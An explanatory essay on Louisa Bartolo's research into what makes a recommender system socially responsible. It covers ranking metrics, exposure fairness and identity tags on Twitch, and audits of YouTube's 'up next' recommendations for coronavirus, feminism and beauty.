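# Louisa Bartolo on what makes a good recommendation

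## How recommender systems are usually judged, and where Bartolo's question begins

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos, books or live streams, for a user who has not asked for a particular one. Amazon, Netflix, Spotify and YouTube depend on them. The companies that run these systems and the researchers who study them mostly judge them by engagement and accuracy. Engagement is what users do with the recommended items, which companies measure through signals such as clicks, watch time and purchases. Accuracy is how well a ranked list matches what the user wants, or what someone judges or predicts the user wants.

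Both measures concern the person who receives the recommendation. Louisa Bartolo, a media and platform-governance researcher with a doctorate from Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Australia, starts with the people these measures leave out. A recommendation can please its recipient and still disadvantage somebody else, and she asks what standards would take that into account.

### From signals to a ranked list

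A recommender starts from records of behaviour. The computer scientist Jeffrey Chan divided these into direct and indirect signals at the *News and Media Symposium* (2021), where Bartolo also spoke, held by ADM+S, the Australian research centre for automated decision-making. A rating is a direct signal, while past searches and the time someone spends on a video or an Amazon page are indirect signals. Indirect signals are harder to interpret. Castells and Jannach (2023) point out in *Recommender Systems* that a purchase does not prove that the buyer liked the item, and that such data usually contain no record of dislike. A missing entry may mean that the user would hate the item or that they never came across it.

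The system then compares users with one another, or items with one another. Comparing users' past choices is known as collaborative filtering, and Castells and Jannach illustrate it with a table of five users and five items. User 1 rated the first three items 3, 4 and 3, and has not rated items 4 and 5. User 2 gave items 2 and 3 the same ratings as user 1 did, and rated item 5 a 5. User 5 also agrees with user 1 on every item both have rated, and rated item 4 a 2. A system that relies on users with similar ratings would therefore recommend item 5 to user 1 ahead of item 4. The calculation requires no information about what item 5 is, who made it or why user 2 liked it.

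Content-based filtering instead looks for items that resemble those the user liked before. Many services combine the two methods. Amazon's bookstore uses collaborative filtering for its "Other customers also bought" lists, which Tech Policy Press' *Auditing Amazon Recommender Systems* calls an editorial choice. That seems right, because a bookshop could arrange its suggestions by subject or by a bookseller's judgement, and somebody decided to use other people's purchases.

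A large service cannot carefully score every item in its catalogue for every visitor. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models to Overcome Recommender System Challenges* (2025) explains that a fast first stage, candidate generation, therefore cuts the catalogue down to a small set of plausible items. A slower, more precise model then ranks only that set, so it never considers items that the first stage missed.

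The ranking model scores each item by its predicted usefulness to a user, and the items with the highest scores go on that user's list. Engineers adjust the model until its predictions fit past behaviour as closely as possible. They may then add business rules, for instance to meet marketing constraints.

Finally, the user responds, and the system uses the response as data for the next round of recommendations. Castells and Jannach stress that recommendations often change what people do as well as predict it. This makes the evidence somewhat circular, because a book the system never displayed had fewer chances to sell, and its poor sales then make the system less likely to recommend it.

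### What the two yardsticks measure

YouTube's "up next" feature, which lists the videos to watch after the current one, is an example of a ranking based partly on engagement. According to Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, a study that Bartolo co-wrote, the feature typically favours recent uploads with many views and long average watch times, and also takes account of likes and dislikes. Cobbe and Singh (2019) argue in *Regulating Recommending* that platforms largely show people whatever they expect to raise engagement and income and to strengthen their place in the market, and that they often care little what the material contains.

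Engagement is an attractive measure because it is cheap to collect and available within seconds. It is also informative, since a viewer who finishes a video probably got something out of it. But people also finish videos that make them furious, and watch time alone can't show which viewers those are.

Accuracy is the more academic measure. Its best-known formula is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). At the ADM+S symposium, the information-retrieval researcher Mark Sanderson said most academics use NDCG to decide whether a search engine is any good. Recommender research borrows much of its evaluation method, including NDCG, from search.

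The calculation begins with a relevance grade for each item, which may come from human raters or from the user's own behaviour. Each grade is then divided by the base-2 logarithm of the item's rank plus one, and the results are added up:

DCG = grade₁ / log₂(2) + grade₂ / log₂(3) + grade₃ / log₂(4) + …

The division gives each position a weight. First place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29, so a good item counts for less the lower it is in the list. The evaluator then normalises the sum by dividing it by the sum for the ideal order, in which the grades run from highest to lowest, so a perfect list scores 1.

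Suppose a reader is browsing for books on women's history. Book A has a relevance grade of 3 for this reader, and books B and C each have a grade of 1. The system puts B first, A second and C third.

| Rank | Weight | System's order | Adds | Ideal order | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | B (grade 1) | 1.00 | A (grade 3) | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | A (grade 3) | 1.89 | B (grade 1) | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.50 | C (grade 1) | 0.50 | C (grade 1) | 0.50 |
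| Total | | | 3.39 | | 4.13 |

The list scores 3.39 / 4.13, or about 0.82. It loses points because the best book is in second place.

If B and C swap places, the score is still 0.82, because the two books have the same grade. But if the position weights are even a rough guide to readers' attention, C's author now gets twice as much of it as before and B's author half as much. The score would be the same whether C's author was a celebrity and B's a newcomer, or the other way round. The formula also has no term for people who will never see the list. If book A is full of contempt for women and this reader loves it, A keeps its grade of 3 and stays at the top of the ideal order.

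Mathematically, nothing stops an evaluator from putting other interests into the grades, so one could argue that the grades are at fault. Castells and Jannach say explicitly that the usefulness a system maximises need not be the consumer's alone and could include the profit of the business. Researchers have also built measures for whole lists, such as how varied they are, and a large literature now deals with fairness. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, distinguishes fairness to users, which usually means that everyone gets recommendations of similar quality, from fairness to items, which usually concerns exposure, the share of users' attention that an item or its maker can expect from its place in a ranking. Researchers therefore recognise that accuracy is incomplete. Still, Rampisela files fairness under evaluation "beyond effectiveness",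 which treats other interests as additions to how well the system serves its users.

Sanderson himself wondered whether a formula as simple as NDCG captures how people really feel about their results. Bartolo, speaking after him, also addressed evaluation, but she said that people have sometimes conceived the usual tools in quite narrow technical terms when broader social questions are at stake. A formula that measured satisfaction perfectly could resolve Sanderson's doubt but not Bartolo's concern.

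### The other people with a stake

Computer scientists have terms for the other people involved. In *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025) observe that research has focused almost exclusively on the end user's experience. They also describe the providers, who make the items or are otherwise responsible for them, and the organisation that runs the system, which may want customers to buy more at a time whether or not the customers want to.

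Recommendations also affect some people less directly. A songwriter earns royalties when a streaming service recommends someone else's performance of the song. When a system suggests children's books to teachers, its suggestions affect the children and their parents. Burke and colleagues also include third parties, who don't deal directly with the system but have an interest in how it works or feel its effects, such as a government agency that polices discrimination in hiring. Chan gives the example of people living on a quiet street where a navigation app sends traffic.

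These interests conflict. A music service may earn more by favouring popular artists, which makes it harder for little-known ones to find an audience. Chan told the symposium that it is typically impossible to maximise everyone's benefit at once. Mathematical tools can help find the best compromise once somebody has decided how much each interest should count, but he thought that decision needed social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers.

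Evaluation is also difficult in practice because the standard research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except consumers, according to Burke and colleagues, and platforms are often reluctant to discuss the other interests they weigh. But measuring how a system affects these other groups does not require the platform to have designed for them or to change anything, so outsiders such as Bartolo can attempt it.

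### Bartolo's doctorate and related work

Bartolo came to recommender systems from politics. QUT's *Louisa Bartolo* lists a bachelor's degree in social and political sciences from Cambridge and a master's in international public policy from University College London. She mentioned this background at the symposium when a questioner raised political polarisation. She said that cultural spaces that are supposed to be non-political very quickly become political, and she thought researchers had to grapple with that.

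Bartolo completed her doctorate in December 2023. In her thesis, *You might like this, but at what cost?*, she set out to define socially responsible recommendation and make the idea usable in practice. Her research combines conceptual work with algorithm audits, which test a system from outside by collecting and analysing its outputs. ADM+S's *Louisa Bartolo* gives the guiding question as "What would it mean for platforms to nudge responsibly?" and names two particular concerns: recommendation around contentious historical debates, and historically under-represented creators' demands for more visibility.

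Bartolo's case study for the first concern is the Amazon bookstore, where a shopper who looks up feminism or critical race theory gets suggestions for what to read next. For the second, she chose Twitch, a live-streaming site best known for video games. Twitch says it selects recommended channels based on a viewer's region, language, interactions and watch history. But staff pick the channels in the carousel at the top of the home page, which may include advertiser-sponsored content, according to the company's guide, *Recommendations On Twitch*. Anyone who wants to hold the site responsible for what it promotes therefore has to consider staff decisions as well as the ranking model.

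In 2023, while finishing the thesis, Bartolo gave a keynote at NORMalize, a workshop on the values that should guide the design and evaluation of recommender systems. Her biography on the workshop's *Keynote* page lists the thesis under a different title, *Algorithmic recommendation as repair work*, with a subtitle describing its aim as a more just distribution of attention on cultural and entertainment platforms. The biography also lists her among the experts who contributed to discussions for a position statement on recommendation by the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator.

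She co-wrote her other relevant publications. The 2021 YouTube study had five authors, including Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández and Nicolas Suzor, who also supervised her doctorate. In 2023 she and Matamoros-Fernández wrote a short essay on the term "online harm". Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023) also wrote about comedy and content rules in *Humour as an online safety issue*.

### From what platforms remove to what they promote

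The humour article belongs to an older debate about where platforms should draw the line on removing content and how well they can apply it. According to Internet Policy Review's summary, the article criticises platforms for taking down important harmless jokes while failing to deal with humour that sows division and hate.

Bartolo's work on recommendation concerns what happens to the content that platforms allow. At the ADM+S symposium, she placed her doctorate within a recent shift in research. People had tended to think of content moderation as removal, but researchers were now looking at how platforms recommend and amplify material and steer attention through what some call digital nudges. Cobbe and Singh had similarly observed two years earlier that the regulatory debate focused on the content platforms host and gave comparatively little attention to recommending. They argued that dissemination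 can turn fairly innocuous material into a more serious problem. For example, one book sneering at feminism hardly matters in a catalogue of millions, but it might if it appeared at the top of every related list.

The older framing persisted in 2025, when a Lawfare podcast with DiResta, Iyer and colleagues introduced its subject by saying that conversations about social media often focus on what stays up and what comes down. Lawmakers have moved faster. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, a policy paper of December 2025, reports a decade of attempts to regulate how platforms sort and deliver content, and warns that too much such regulation invites government control over the flow of information. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents* notes that amplification does good as well as harm, since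 it is also how people discover new artists and ideas.

The free-speech worry is serious for any law that tells platforms what to rank highly. It has less force when the question is what a platform should promote voluntarily, because a platform that makes recommendations has to promote something. It can choose not to remove a video, but it still needs some rule for choosing which videos to recommend in spaces such as YouTube's "up next" panel, which has room for between 4 and 60 videos, according to Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues.

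## Bartolo's standards: social cost, diversity with a purpose and a fair share of attention

Bartolo sketched her standards in a five-minute talk at the ADM+S symposium in October 2021 and in the discussion that followed. She was two years from finishing her thesis, and she credited the main ideas to other scholars.

### Costs that fall on other people

Bartolo agreed that a recommendation should satisfy the person who receives it, but said there is also a broader social cost. She called this cost "social externalities", a term she took from the philosopher Silvia Milano. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit to someone outside a transaction, such as factory smoke drifting over the neighbours' washing. A social externality of a recommendation affects people other than the user who receives it.

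Her two examples were systems that promote content which lowers the value people place on women, and systems that keep gaming spaces homogeneous. These harms arise in different ways. In the first case, the harm starts with a particular item. A man buys a book that a shop suggested, comes to think less of women and treats his female colleagues worse. He is happy and the shop has made a sale, but his colleagues are worse off.

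In the second case, each recommendation may be fine on its own. A viewer opens Twitch, gets a man playing League of Legends and enjoys the evening. But if millions of viewers get much the same thing every evening, women who stream stay hard to find, and other women may conclude that Twitch is not for them. An evaluation will miss this social cost unless it adds up the recommendations across users.

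Both examples depend on the claim that recommendations change what people think of women or who feels welcome. Bartolo offered no evidence for either effect in her talk, and both would be hard to measure. People also disagree about which effects are harmful. Everyone dislikes a factory's smoke, but a reader who believes feminism has done harm would count an anti-feminist bestseller as a benefit to society. An evaluator who uses the idea of an externality will consider other people, but still needs some view of what is good or bad for them.

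### What diversity is for

Recommending a wider variety of things may not avoid that judgement, because speakers at the symposium used "diversity" to mean different things. For Chan, on the engineering side, it usually meant content unlike what the user typically sees, though it could also mean promoting producers whom the system rarely recommends. Sanderson talked about ambiguous searches. Someone who types "ACL" may mean a knee ligament, a group of Christian librarians or a car repairer in Melbourne, so a good results page covers several meanings.

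Patrik Wikström, who studies music streaming at QUT, told the ADM+S audience that over recent decades people had come to listen to more artists from more countries, while the songs sounded increasingly alike. Whether music has become more diverse therefore depends on what one measures. He also reported that about 57,000 of Spotify's 8 million artists, less than one percent, generated 90 percent of the revenue. Critics find this alarming, but Spotify was proud that the number of artists generating that share had roughly quadrupled in six years.

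Bartolo thought it slightly odd to treat diversity as good in itself. She followed Natali Helberger, a scholar of news recommendation, who has argued for "diversity with a mission", which means first deciding what the diversity should achieve. Bartolo gave the example of a service that carries material both for and against vaccination. Few people would want its recommendations to split evenly between the two, even though that would be the most diverse mix by a simple count of viewpoints.

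She made a similar point about "rabbit holes", the worry that recommenders lead people towards ever narrower and more extreme material. She said people are mostly troubled by extremism and polarisation. That seems right, since few people would worry about someone who watches only knitting videos, even though that is a very narrow range of material.

Bartolo said the underlying question in Helberger's work on news is what sort of democracy one wants to live in. For entertainment and culture, her own field, she named social justice, inclusion and representation as the goals. These point towards social diversity, which means representing different identity and class groups both in the works a system recommends and among the people who made them. A list of books can have a different author for every title and still lack social diversity.

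Bartolo's standard doesn't settle who chooses the goal. The vaccine example persuades largely because the medical evidence is so one-sided. No comparable evidence settles how prominent a critic of feminism should be in a bookshop, and many customers reject Bartolo's idea of social justice or have another one. The example shows that diversity needs a purpose, but not that hers is the right one for Amazon. She admitted that this was fraught territory. The difficulty is familiar in the field. *NORMalize*, a tutorial on designing and evaluating recommender systems with explicit values in mind, says that deciding which norms to put first is challenging.

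Bartolo could fairly reply that platforms already have goals. Chan pointed out that commercial services exist to make money and worry that users will leave if too many recommendations seem irrelevant. Where this conflicts with social norms, he thought the remedy might be a different business model, or regulation of the kind traditional media already face. Chen and Zhu (2025), in *Precarious Digital Labour and Emerging Challenges for Streamers on Twitch*, found that Twitch controls streamers' visibility, income and conduct much as an employer would, while avoiding an employer's obligations.

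So the system already had values before Bartolo proposed hers. That doesn't mean the company should be the one to apply hers, and a firm with that much power over people's livelihoods is a questionable judge of social justice. This is less of a problem in her Twitch case than in Amazon's bookstore, because streamers had asked for some of the changes.

### Two kinds of fairness on Twitch

Bartolo chose Twitch partly because it belongs to a gaming culture that she called toxic and misogynistic. By October 2021, the company had recently changed its recommendations to make them what it called "fairer". Bartolo took this to mean giving streamers with small audiences more visibility on the home page. Twitch had also introduced voluntary identity tags, short labels that streamers can attach to their broadcasts. A woman could, for instance, mark her stream as female. Twitch added the tags at streamers'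 request to help viewers find people from a particular group. The tags also made it possible for Bartolo to study how socially diverse the home page was, as well as how much visibility it gave small channels.

Both questions concern exposure fairness, the requirement that makers or groups share exposure by some defensible rule. The two questions can have different answers, as shown by this invented example, which is not Bartolo's method. Suppose a page has four slots, which attract attention in proportion to the position weights in the previous section's ranking formula: 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 (2.56 in total). Two men with small audiences have the top two slots, and two women with large audiences have the bottom two. The small streamers get 1.63 / 2.56, or 64 percent, of the exposure, and the women get the remaining 36 percent.

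| Order of the four slots | Small streamers' share | Women's share |
|---|---|---|
| Small man, small man, large woman, large woman | 64% | 36% |
| Small man, large woman, small man, large woman | 59% | 41% |
| Large woman, large woman, small man, small man | 36% | 64% |
| Small woman, small man, large woman, large woman | 64% | 75% |

("Small" and "large" refer to the streamer's audience.)

The first three rows show the same four people in different orders. Every point of exposure the women gain comes from the small streamers, because nobody on the page belongs to both groups. A platform that aimed only to help small channels would prefer the first row and could truthfully report progress, even though the women's share is lowest there.

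The last row replaces one of the men with a woman who has a small audience. The small streamers keep their 64 percent, and the women's share rises to 75 percent. The conflict therefore depends heavily on which channels are eligible for the page. If an earlier stage of the system never selects small channels run by women, reordering the remaining channels can only raise one group's share by lowering the other's.

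The percentages alone also can't show which row is fair. If men and women should get equal exposure, 36 percent is too little for the women. But if exposure should match the make-up of the streaming population, and women were a fifth of streamers, 36 percent would be nearly double their share. Somebody has to choose the rule and defend it, which again raises the question of who sets the goal.

In *Algoritmo masculino, branco e heteronormativo*, Dallegrave, Pase and Fontoura (2022) recorded the carousel at the top of the home page in Brazil every day in August 2021, two months before Bartolo's talk. They opened the page around midday in a private browser window, to limit personalisation, and noted the eight featured streamers. This gave 248 appearances by 114 people over the month. Men accounted for 199 appearances and women for 44, or about 18 percent. White streamers accounted for 214. Black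 and mixed-race streamers appeared 15 times, and none of those appearances was by a woman.

Small channels did poorly too. Twitch's highest status is Partner, for streamers who have a contract with the company. Affiliates rank below Partners and earn money on lesser terms. Partners filled 223 of the 248 places and Affiliates 18. Status is only a rough guide to audience size, but these numbers suggest that the conflict in the invented example was not a pressing problem on this carousel. Twitch could have given more places to both women and small channels, most simply by featuring women who were not yet Partners.

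Dallegrave and her co-authors conclude that the algorithm reproduces the gaming world's existing patterns of oppression, but their counts support a narrower claim. They had no figures for how many Brazilian streamers were women or Black, so they could not tell how far the mix of streamers in the carousel differed from the pool it drew on. They mention Wakanda Streamers, a Brazilian project that promotes Black streamers, but its existence doesn't show how many there are. They also could not tell from a count of what appears on the page which choices were made by the software and which by staff or advertisers.

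For two days during the study, the bank Itaú used the carousel to publicise a diversity project it ran with Twitch. The 16 featured places on those days went to 11 men and 5 women. That was a better share for women than over the whole month, so anyone who checked only gender would have seen an improvement, but all 16 appearances were by white streamers.

Twitch now describes the carousel as a mixture of staff picks and channels its software selects. It may highlight "particular segments" of creators or special events, and it varies by region. Since an earlier version of its guide, Twitch has added the viewer's device, login state and age to the signals it lists for recommended channels. A streamer's identity is not among the listed signals. Tags appear in the guide, but as something viewers can search by. Twitch describes recommendations as important in helping creators grow, but does not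 commit to any particular distribution of exposure among them.

### Merit, demand and repair

Many streamers and viewers would object that attention should go to those who earn it. On this view, a Partner has worked for years to build an audience, viewers have chosen to spend their time watching, and promoting someone else on the home page because of their identity is an insult to both the Partner and the viewers.

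Dallegrave and her co-authors answer with the work of Christopher Paul, a game scholar who has criticised meritocracy in video games. Paul argues that success at games reflects talent, but also the time and money a person could spend on them, whether anyone encouraged them to play, and luck in finding games that interested them. A contest with the same rules for everyone can therefore still reward earlier advantages. On Twitch, a place on the carousel also brings a channel viewers, who help it qualify for the status that most featured channels already have.

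This makes audience size a weaker measure of merit, but not a worthless one. Some channels are popular because they are good, and viewers' tastes deserve some respect. Chan's commercial point also applies to the streamers Bartolo wants to help, because if visitors dislike what the home page offers and leave, there is less attention to share out.

Still, companies do not always defer to demand. Sanderson recalled that during George W. Bush's presidency, a search for "miserable failure" brought up the White House website first. He asked the man in charge of the algorithm whether that was right, and the man replied, "it's what the internet wants". Sanderson told the ADM+S symposium that no search engine would give that answer today. He had since heard a Google employee explain that the company had begun relying on sources it had identified as trustworthy for medical searches, because the subject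 was too important to leave to the algorithms.

A bad evening's streaming is less serious than bad medical advice, so the case for overriding demand on Twitch is weaker, but doing so would also cause less harm. Twitch says that viewers can sort channels by audience size and that popularity helps determine search suggestions. Because large channels can also reach viewers in these ways, losing a few carousel places would probably hurt them less than gaining one would help a newcomer. Viewer demand is a stronger objection to fixed quotas across the site than to reserving part of one prominent panel.

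Demand can also accurately reflect an unfair society. Kylie Pappalardo, who chaired the session and supervised Bartolo's doctorate, raised the work of Safiya Noble, who has written about image searches for "executive" that return white men. Such results may match the world as it is, which leaves the question of whether a system should reproduce it. Sanderson answered that journalists and social scientists keep finding such cases and companies fix them, partly from fear of embarrassment.

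An earlier title of Bartolo's thesis was *Algorithmic recommendation as repair work*. The biography on the *Keynote* page describes the thesis as developing "empirically grounded normative frameworks", meaning standards for what platforms ought to do, based on evidence of what they actually do. The biography does not define repair work, but the subtitle calls for a more just distribution, so repair evidently has to do with correcting who gets attention. The biography also does not say how large a correction would be just or when the work would be finished.

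### What identity tags can and cannot show

Measuring social diversity requires knowing who belongs to which group. Bartolo planned to rely on the voluntary tags, which let streamers describe themselves so that researchers don't have to guess.

The tags are an imperfect record. In *To Tag or Not To Tag*, Lopez and Freeman (2022) studied the first tag of this kind, "LGBTQIA+", which Twitch introduced in late 2018. They analysed 40 threads and 341 comments from Reddit's Twitch forum, written between 2015 and April 2021. Before the tag existed, streamers often posted that they could not find others like themselves. Those posts stopped after it was introduced, so the tag evidently helped.

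But Twitch had defined the tag to cover allies as well as members of the group. Some commenters welcomed this as a sign that a stream was safe. Others thought allies were crowding out the people the tag should help, and trans streamers complained that viewers still could not find them. One gay man avoided streams with the tag because he thought most people used it as free advertising. In May 2021, after the study period, Twitch added more specific tags, including "Queer" and "Ally".

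Tag counts can therefore overstate a page's diversity when an ally uses the older tag, and understate it when a gay streamer uses none. In the Brazilian carousel study, the LGBTQIA+ tag appeared in only 10 of 248 places, and Dallegrave and colleagues acknowledge that other featured streamers may have belonged to the group. For race, they relied on what they could see on camera or read in channel descriptions. They could not classify 19 appearances, more than the 15 they classified as Black or mixed-race. Guessing from appearance doesn't depend on tags, but it means researchers decide other people's identities for them.

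If Twitch used tags to hand out places on its home page, the tags would probably become even less reliable. A tag that brings viewers is worth money, and the complaint about free advertising suggests that some people would claim it for that reason. To check their claims, Twitch, a subsidiary of Amazon, would have to ask streamers to prove their sexuality or gender, which seems worse than the original problem.

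Harassment is the more serious objection. A label that helps sympathetic viewers find trans streamers helps abusers find them just as easily. Commenters in the Lopez and Freeman study worried about this, and one who moderated a tagged channel called the tag "a magnet" for people who enjoyed being offensive. The study could not establish whether harassment had become more frequent, and streamers had reported plenty of it before the tag existed.

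The danger was topical when Bartolo spoke. Five weeks earlier, on September 1, 2021, streamers had stayed off Twitch for a day in a protest called #ADayOffTwitch. They were protesting against attacks in which automated or fake accounts flooded the chats of Black, queer and disabled streamers with hate, and in some cases published their names and home addresses. Dallegrave and colleagues report that the site's audience was about 400,000 lower than at the same time a week before. Twitch said it was already taking measures, and sued two people it accused of creating the bots.

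Visibility also benefits the same people. Tran (2024), in *Room with a viewership*, worked with 12 Twitch creators and found that streaming gave marginalised people a means of self-expression and some shelter from hostile gaming communities. Making the tags voluntary lets each streamer weigh those benefits against the risk, which is better than having Twitch or a researcher decide. The choice is still a poor one if tags that make streamers easy to find also make them easy to attack, and a streamer who declines the tags gives up some of the visibility they were supposed to provide.

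The same choice affects what an outside researcher can learn. If a wave of attacks led streamers to remove their tags, the home page would look less diverse in a count based on tags, even if it still featured the same people. If the tags returned after the attacks subsided, the count would rise without Twitch having recommended anyone new. To judge whether the recommender was responsible for a change, a researcher would need to track how many streamers across the whole site used each tag, as well as how many reached the home page.

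## What the studies of YouTube and Amazon found

Outsiders who want to know whether a recommender meets standards like Bartolo's usually can't see its code. She considers this less of an obstacle than it sounds. At the ADM+S symposium, she said the media scholar Taina Bucher's work had inspired her to ask what algorithms do instead of what they are. She suggested that members of the public who ask how a recommender works mostly want to know what it is doing around them. So she looks for patterns over time in what Amazon and Twitch recommend.

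### Why seeing the code would not be enough

This approach, called platform observability, means holding platforms to account by watching what their systems produce over time instead of relying on disclosure of the code. Bartolo took the idea from *Towards platform observability* by Rieder and Hofmann (2020).

Rieder and Hofmann illustrate the limits of disclosure with a spam filter. Users label some messages as spam, and the software learns how strongly each word is associated with that label. Every word in a new message then affects how it is classified, so an inspector can't point to a single rule that explains the result. YouTube is even harder to inspect, because the models that select candidate videos and rank them both learn from the behaviour of a huge number of users. Video makers also change what they upload to match what seems to get promoted. Rieder and Hofmann conclude that platform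 companies neither fully control the results nor fully know what is happening in their systems.

Sanderson was less mystified. He told the ADM+S audience about a professor who saw the code of a famous search engine as an expert witness in a patent case and found it surprisingly straightforward. Sanderson thought academics know the general methods well, though not the exact weights. This is a weak objection to Bartolo, because someone could understand the methods perfectly and still not know whether a search for "feminism" leads to feminists.

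Researchers have to repeat their observations, because the software and its users keep changing, and they need data that companies mostly control. Some get it through agreements with a platform or through its interfaces for software developers. Others scrape it, collecting it automatically from the pages users see. Companies can obstruct all of these methods. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying how it targets advertisements. Rieder and Hofmann want the law to secure access, and *Outside the Black Box* finds elements of their idea in the EU's Digital Services Act.

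### How the "up next" study worked

Bartolo put observability into practice in a study of YouTube with Matamoros-Fernández, Gray, Jean Burgess and Suzor. The team collected its data in the first weeks of the pandemic, so the results describe YouTube's system as it was then, and YouTube has had more than six years to change it.

Every day from 7 March to 22 April 2020, 47 days in all, the team's software searched YouTube for "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty" and kept the top 20 results for each term. It sorted them by upload date, because the researchers wanted channels that were active at the time. It then collected the top five "up next" recommendations for each video, the top five for each of those, and the top five once more:

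- first step: 20 × 5 = 100
- second step: 100 × 5 = 500
- third step: 500 × 5 = 2,500

That comes to as many as 3,100 recommendations a day for each term, or 145,700 over the whole period. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues gave the most weight to the first step because viewers are most likely to reach it.

For each day, they listed the ten videos and the ten channels that YouTube recommended most often, and checked which ones returned on other days. (A channel is the account that uploads videos, such as a broadcaster's.) These are the results for the first step:

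| Search term | Videos recommended on more than one day | Channels recommended on more than one day |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 16 of 281 (5.7%) | 39 of 79 (49.4%) |
| Feminism | 17 of 143 (11.9%) | 30 of 126 (23.8%) |
| Beauty | 17 of 85 (20%) | 22 of 70 (31.4%) |

The videos changed much more than the channels did. In the study's terms, there was more content diversity (variety in the items) than source diversity (variety in who made them). For example, if YouTube recommended ten videos from three broadcasters on Monday and ten new videos from the same three on Tuesday, it could truthfully say that its recommendations were varied, even though three newsrooms produced all of them.

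Some gap between the two columns is inevitable, because a channel can upload many videos and counts as returning when any of them does. The differences between subjects are more informative. The gap is about 44 percentage points for coronavirus, but only 12 for feminism and 11 for beauty. News probably exaggerates the contrast, since reports on daily infections go out of date much faster than make-up tutorials.

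### Coronavirus, feminism and beauty

Large news organisations dominated the recommendations for "coronavirus". NBC News was the most recommended channel at every step, and 14 or 15 of the top 20 channels at each step were American. Fox News, which the researchers associate with Covid-19 misinformation, rose from 17th place at the first step to 7th at the third. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) did not appear at any step, although YouTube was urging video makers to base their coronavirus material on such bodies. The sixth most recommended video at the first step was an interview about the origin of the virus with Judy Mikovits, whom the researchers call a discredited scientist.

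In 2019, YouTube had announced that it would amplify "authoritative voices" and demote "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It did not define authority, so the researchers had to use stand-ins, including a channel's subscriber count and upload frequency, which measure popularity and activity more than reliability. The WHO and the CDC each had fewer than a million subscribers, while most leading news channels had more. YouTube may have favored its news partners over health agencies, or it may have recommended big channels as usual.

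The "feminism" results were more mixed. TEDx Talks, which publishes recorded lectures, came first at every step. But the podcaster Joe Rogan's channel rose from 16th to second, and the study found an anti-feminist trend among the most recommended videos. At the second step, the five most recommended videos all either featured the psychologist Jordan Peterson or concerned a row over the Indian actress Neha Dhupia's comments about violence against women. In one, Peterson objects to the existence of women's studies departments. No channel in the top 20 at any step described itself as feminist. The highest-ranked channel that did, from South Korea, was 37th at the second step.

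The trend was weaker elsewhere in the chain. The most recommended video at the first step was a singing contest from James Corden's talk show, and at the third it was a collection of funny talent-show performances. Someone who kept following the recommendations would often have ended up watching videos unrelated to feminism.

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation may be a "data void", a subject with so little material that a determined group can fill the gap, though they note that popular feminist channels existed. Starting from the newest uploads may also have made a row then in the news more prominent. Without knowing how much feminist and anti-feminist material was available, one can't tell whether YouTube's ranking favoured the anti-feminists. The Brazilian study of Twitch has the same weakness. The viewer gets the same videos either way, so Bartolo's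 question about what the system does can still be answered. But a platform that wanted to fix the problem would need to know the cause, because changing the ranking won't help much if there is little else to recommend.

For "beauty", no news outlets appeared in the top 20. One publisher's channels, with names like "5-Minute Crafts", took eight or nine of the 20 places at each step. Critics have accused this publisher of gaming YouTube's algorithm with frequent uploads and clickbait. Its compilation of 100 cooking tricks was the most recommended video at every step, an odd result for someone interested in beauty. The researchers also found that the leading videos were commercial and stereotyped, and included few people of colour.

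### A different standard for each subject

The researchers, following Rieder, argue that what counts as a "good" recommendation depends on the specific subject. They therefore assessed each subject differently, looking at how videos framed the pandemic, whether videos supported or opposed feminism, and how far commerce and gender stereotypes shaped the idea of beauty. Repeatedly recommending a few trusted sources might be useful during an epidemic but a fault in a debate about feminism.

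The team concluded that YouTube also distinguished between subjects. It seemed to treat vaccination, climate change and elections as important and factual enough for heavy intervention, but not gender or beauty. Bartolo repeated the contrast at the symposium, saying that platforms such as YouTube and Amazon had historically been reluctant to enter fraught areas like feminism.

The reluctance is understandable, since a platform has nothing like medical evidence to defer to on feminism. It could still take a more modest step, such as offering some work by feminists to people who search for feminism, without ruling on who is right.

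The coronavirus results also suggest that intervention is difficult even where the standard is fairly clear. YouTube promoted trusted channels, but a single channel can publish both good and bad material. However, the study cites reports that conspiracy channels lost views after YouTube began demoting borderline videos, so acting on whole channels had some success.

How much YouTube intervened is uncertain. The researchers inferred the intervention from the company's announcements and the pattern of recommendations, and they aimed to describe the system's behaviour without trying to prove what caused it. News organisations were uploading videos constantly in March 2020, and these often reached millions of viewers. A system that favoured recent and popular videos might have recommended many of them without any policy on authority. Similar data from before the policy would help to separate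 the two explanations.

### Location and viewing history

The team's software collected the recommendations from an Australian internet address, which probably explains why Australian channels and English-language sources did well. Later work confirms that location can matter a great deal. *Algorithmic Behaviors Across Regions* (2024) describes a ten-day audit of YouTube's search results that used bots in three places each in the United States and South Africa. Of the top-ten results, 31.55 percent contained Covid-19 misinformation, and the South African bots encountered significantly more of it than the American ones. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of how YouTube prioritises colonial content, used bots on machines inside Kyrgyzstan with the browser's language set to Kyrgyz.

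A more serious gap is that the 2020 software carried no identifying cookies, so it never received YouTube's suggestions based on viewing history. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues call this a significant limitation. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, give some idea of what such a study misses. They created 160 accounts and set up half to favor cars, sports and gaming, and the other half to favor how-to, style and personal videos. They called the first group male-coded and the second female-coded, based on the usual audiences for each category.

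Over 150 steps, every account clicked on videos in its own categories 80 percent of the time and on news and politics 20 percent of the time. Although the accounts had the same level of political interest, YouTube recommended political videos to the two groups that differed in their issues, their ideological leaning, and the people and organisations they featured. The result concerns viewing habits more than gender, since a woman who watches car videos would count as male-coded. Still, a visitor without a history would have received only one set of political recommendations, which would not have revealed that there were others.

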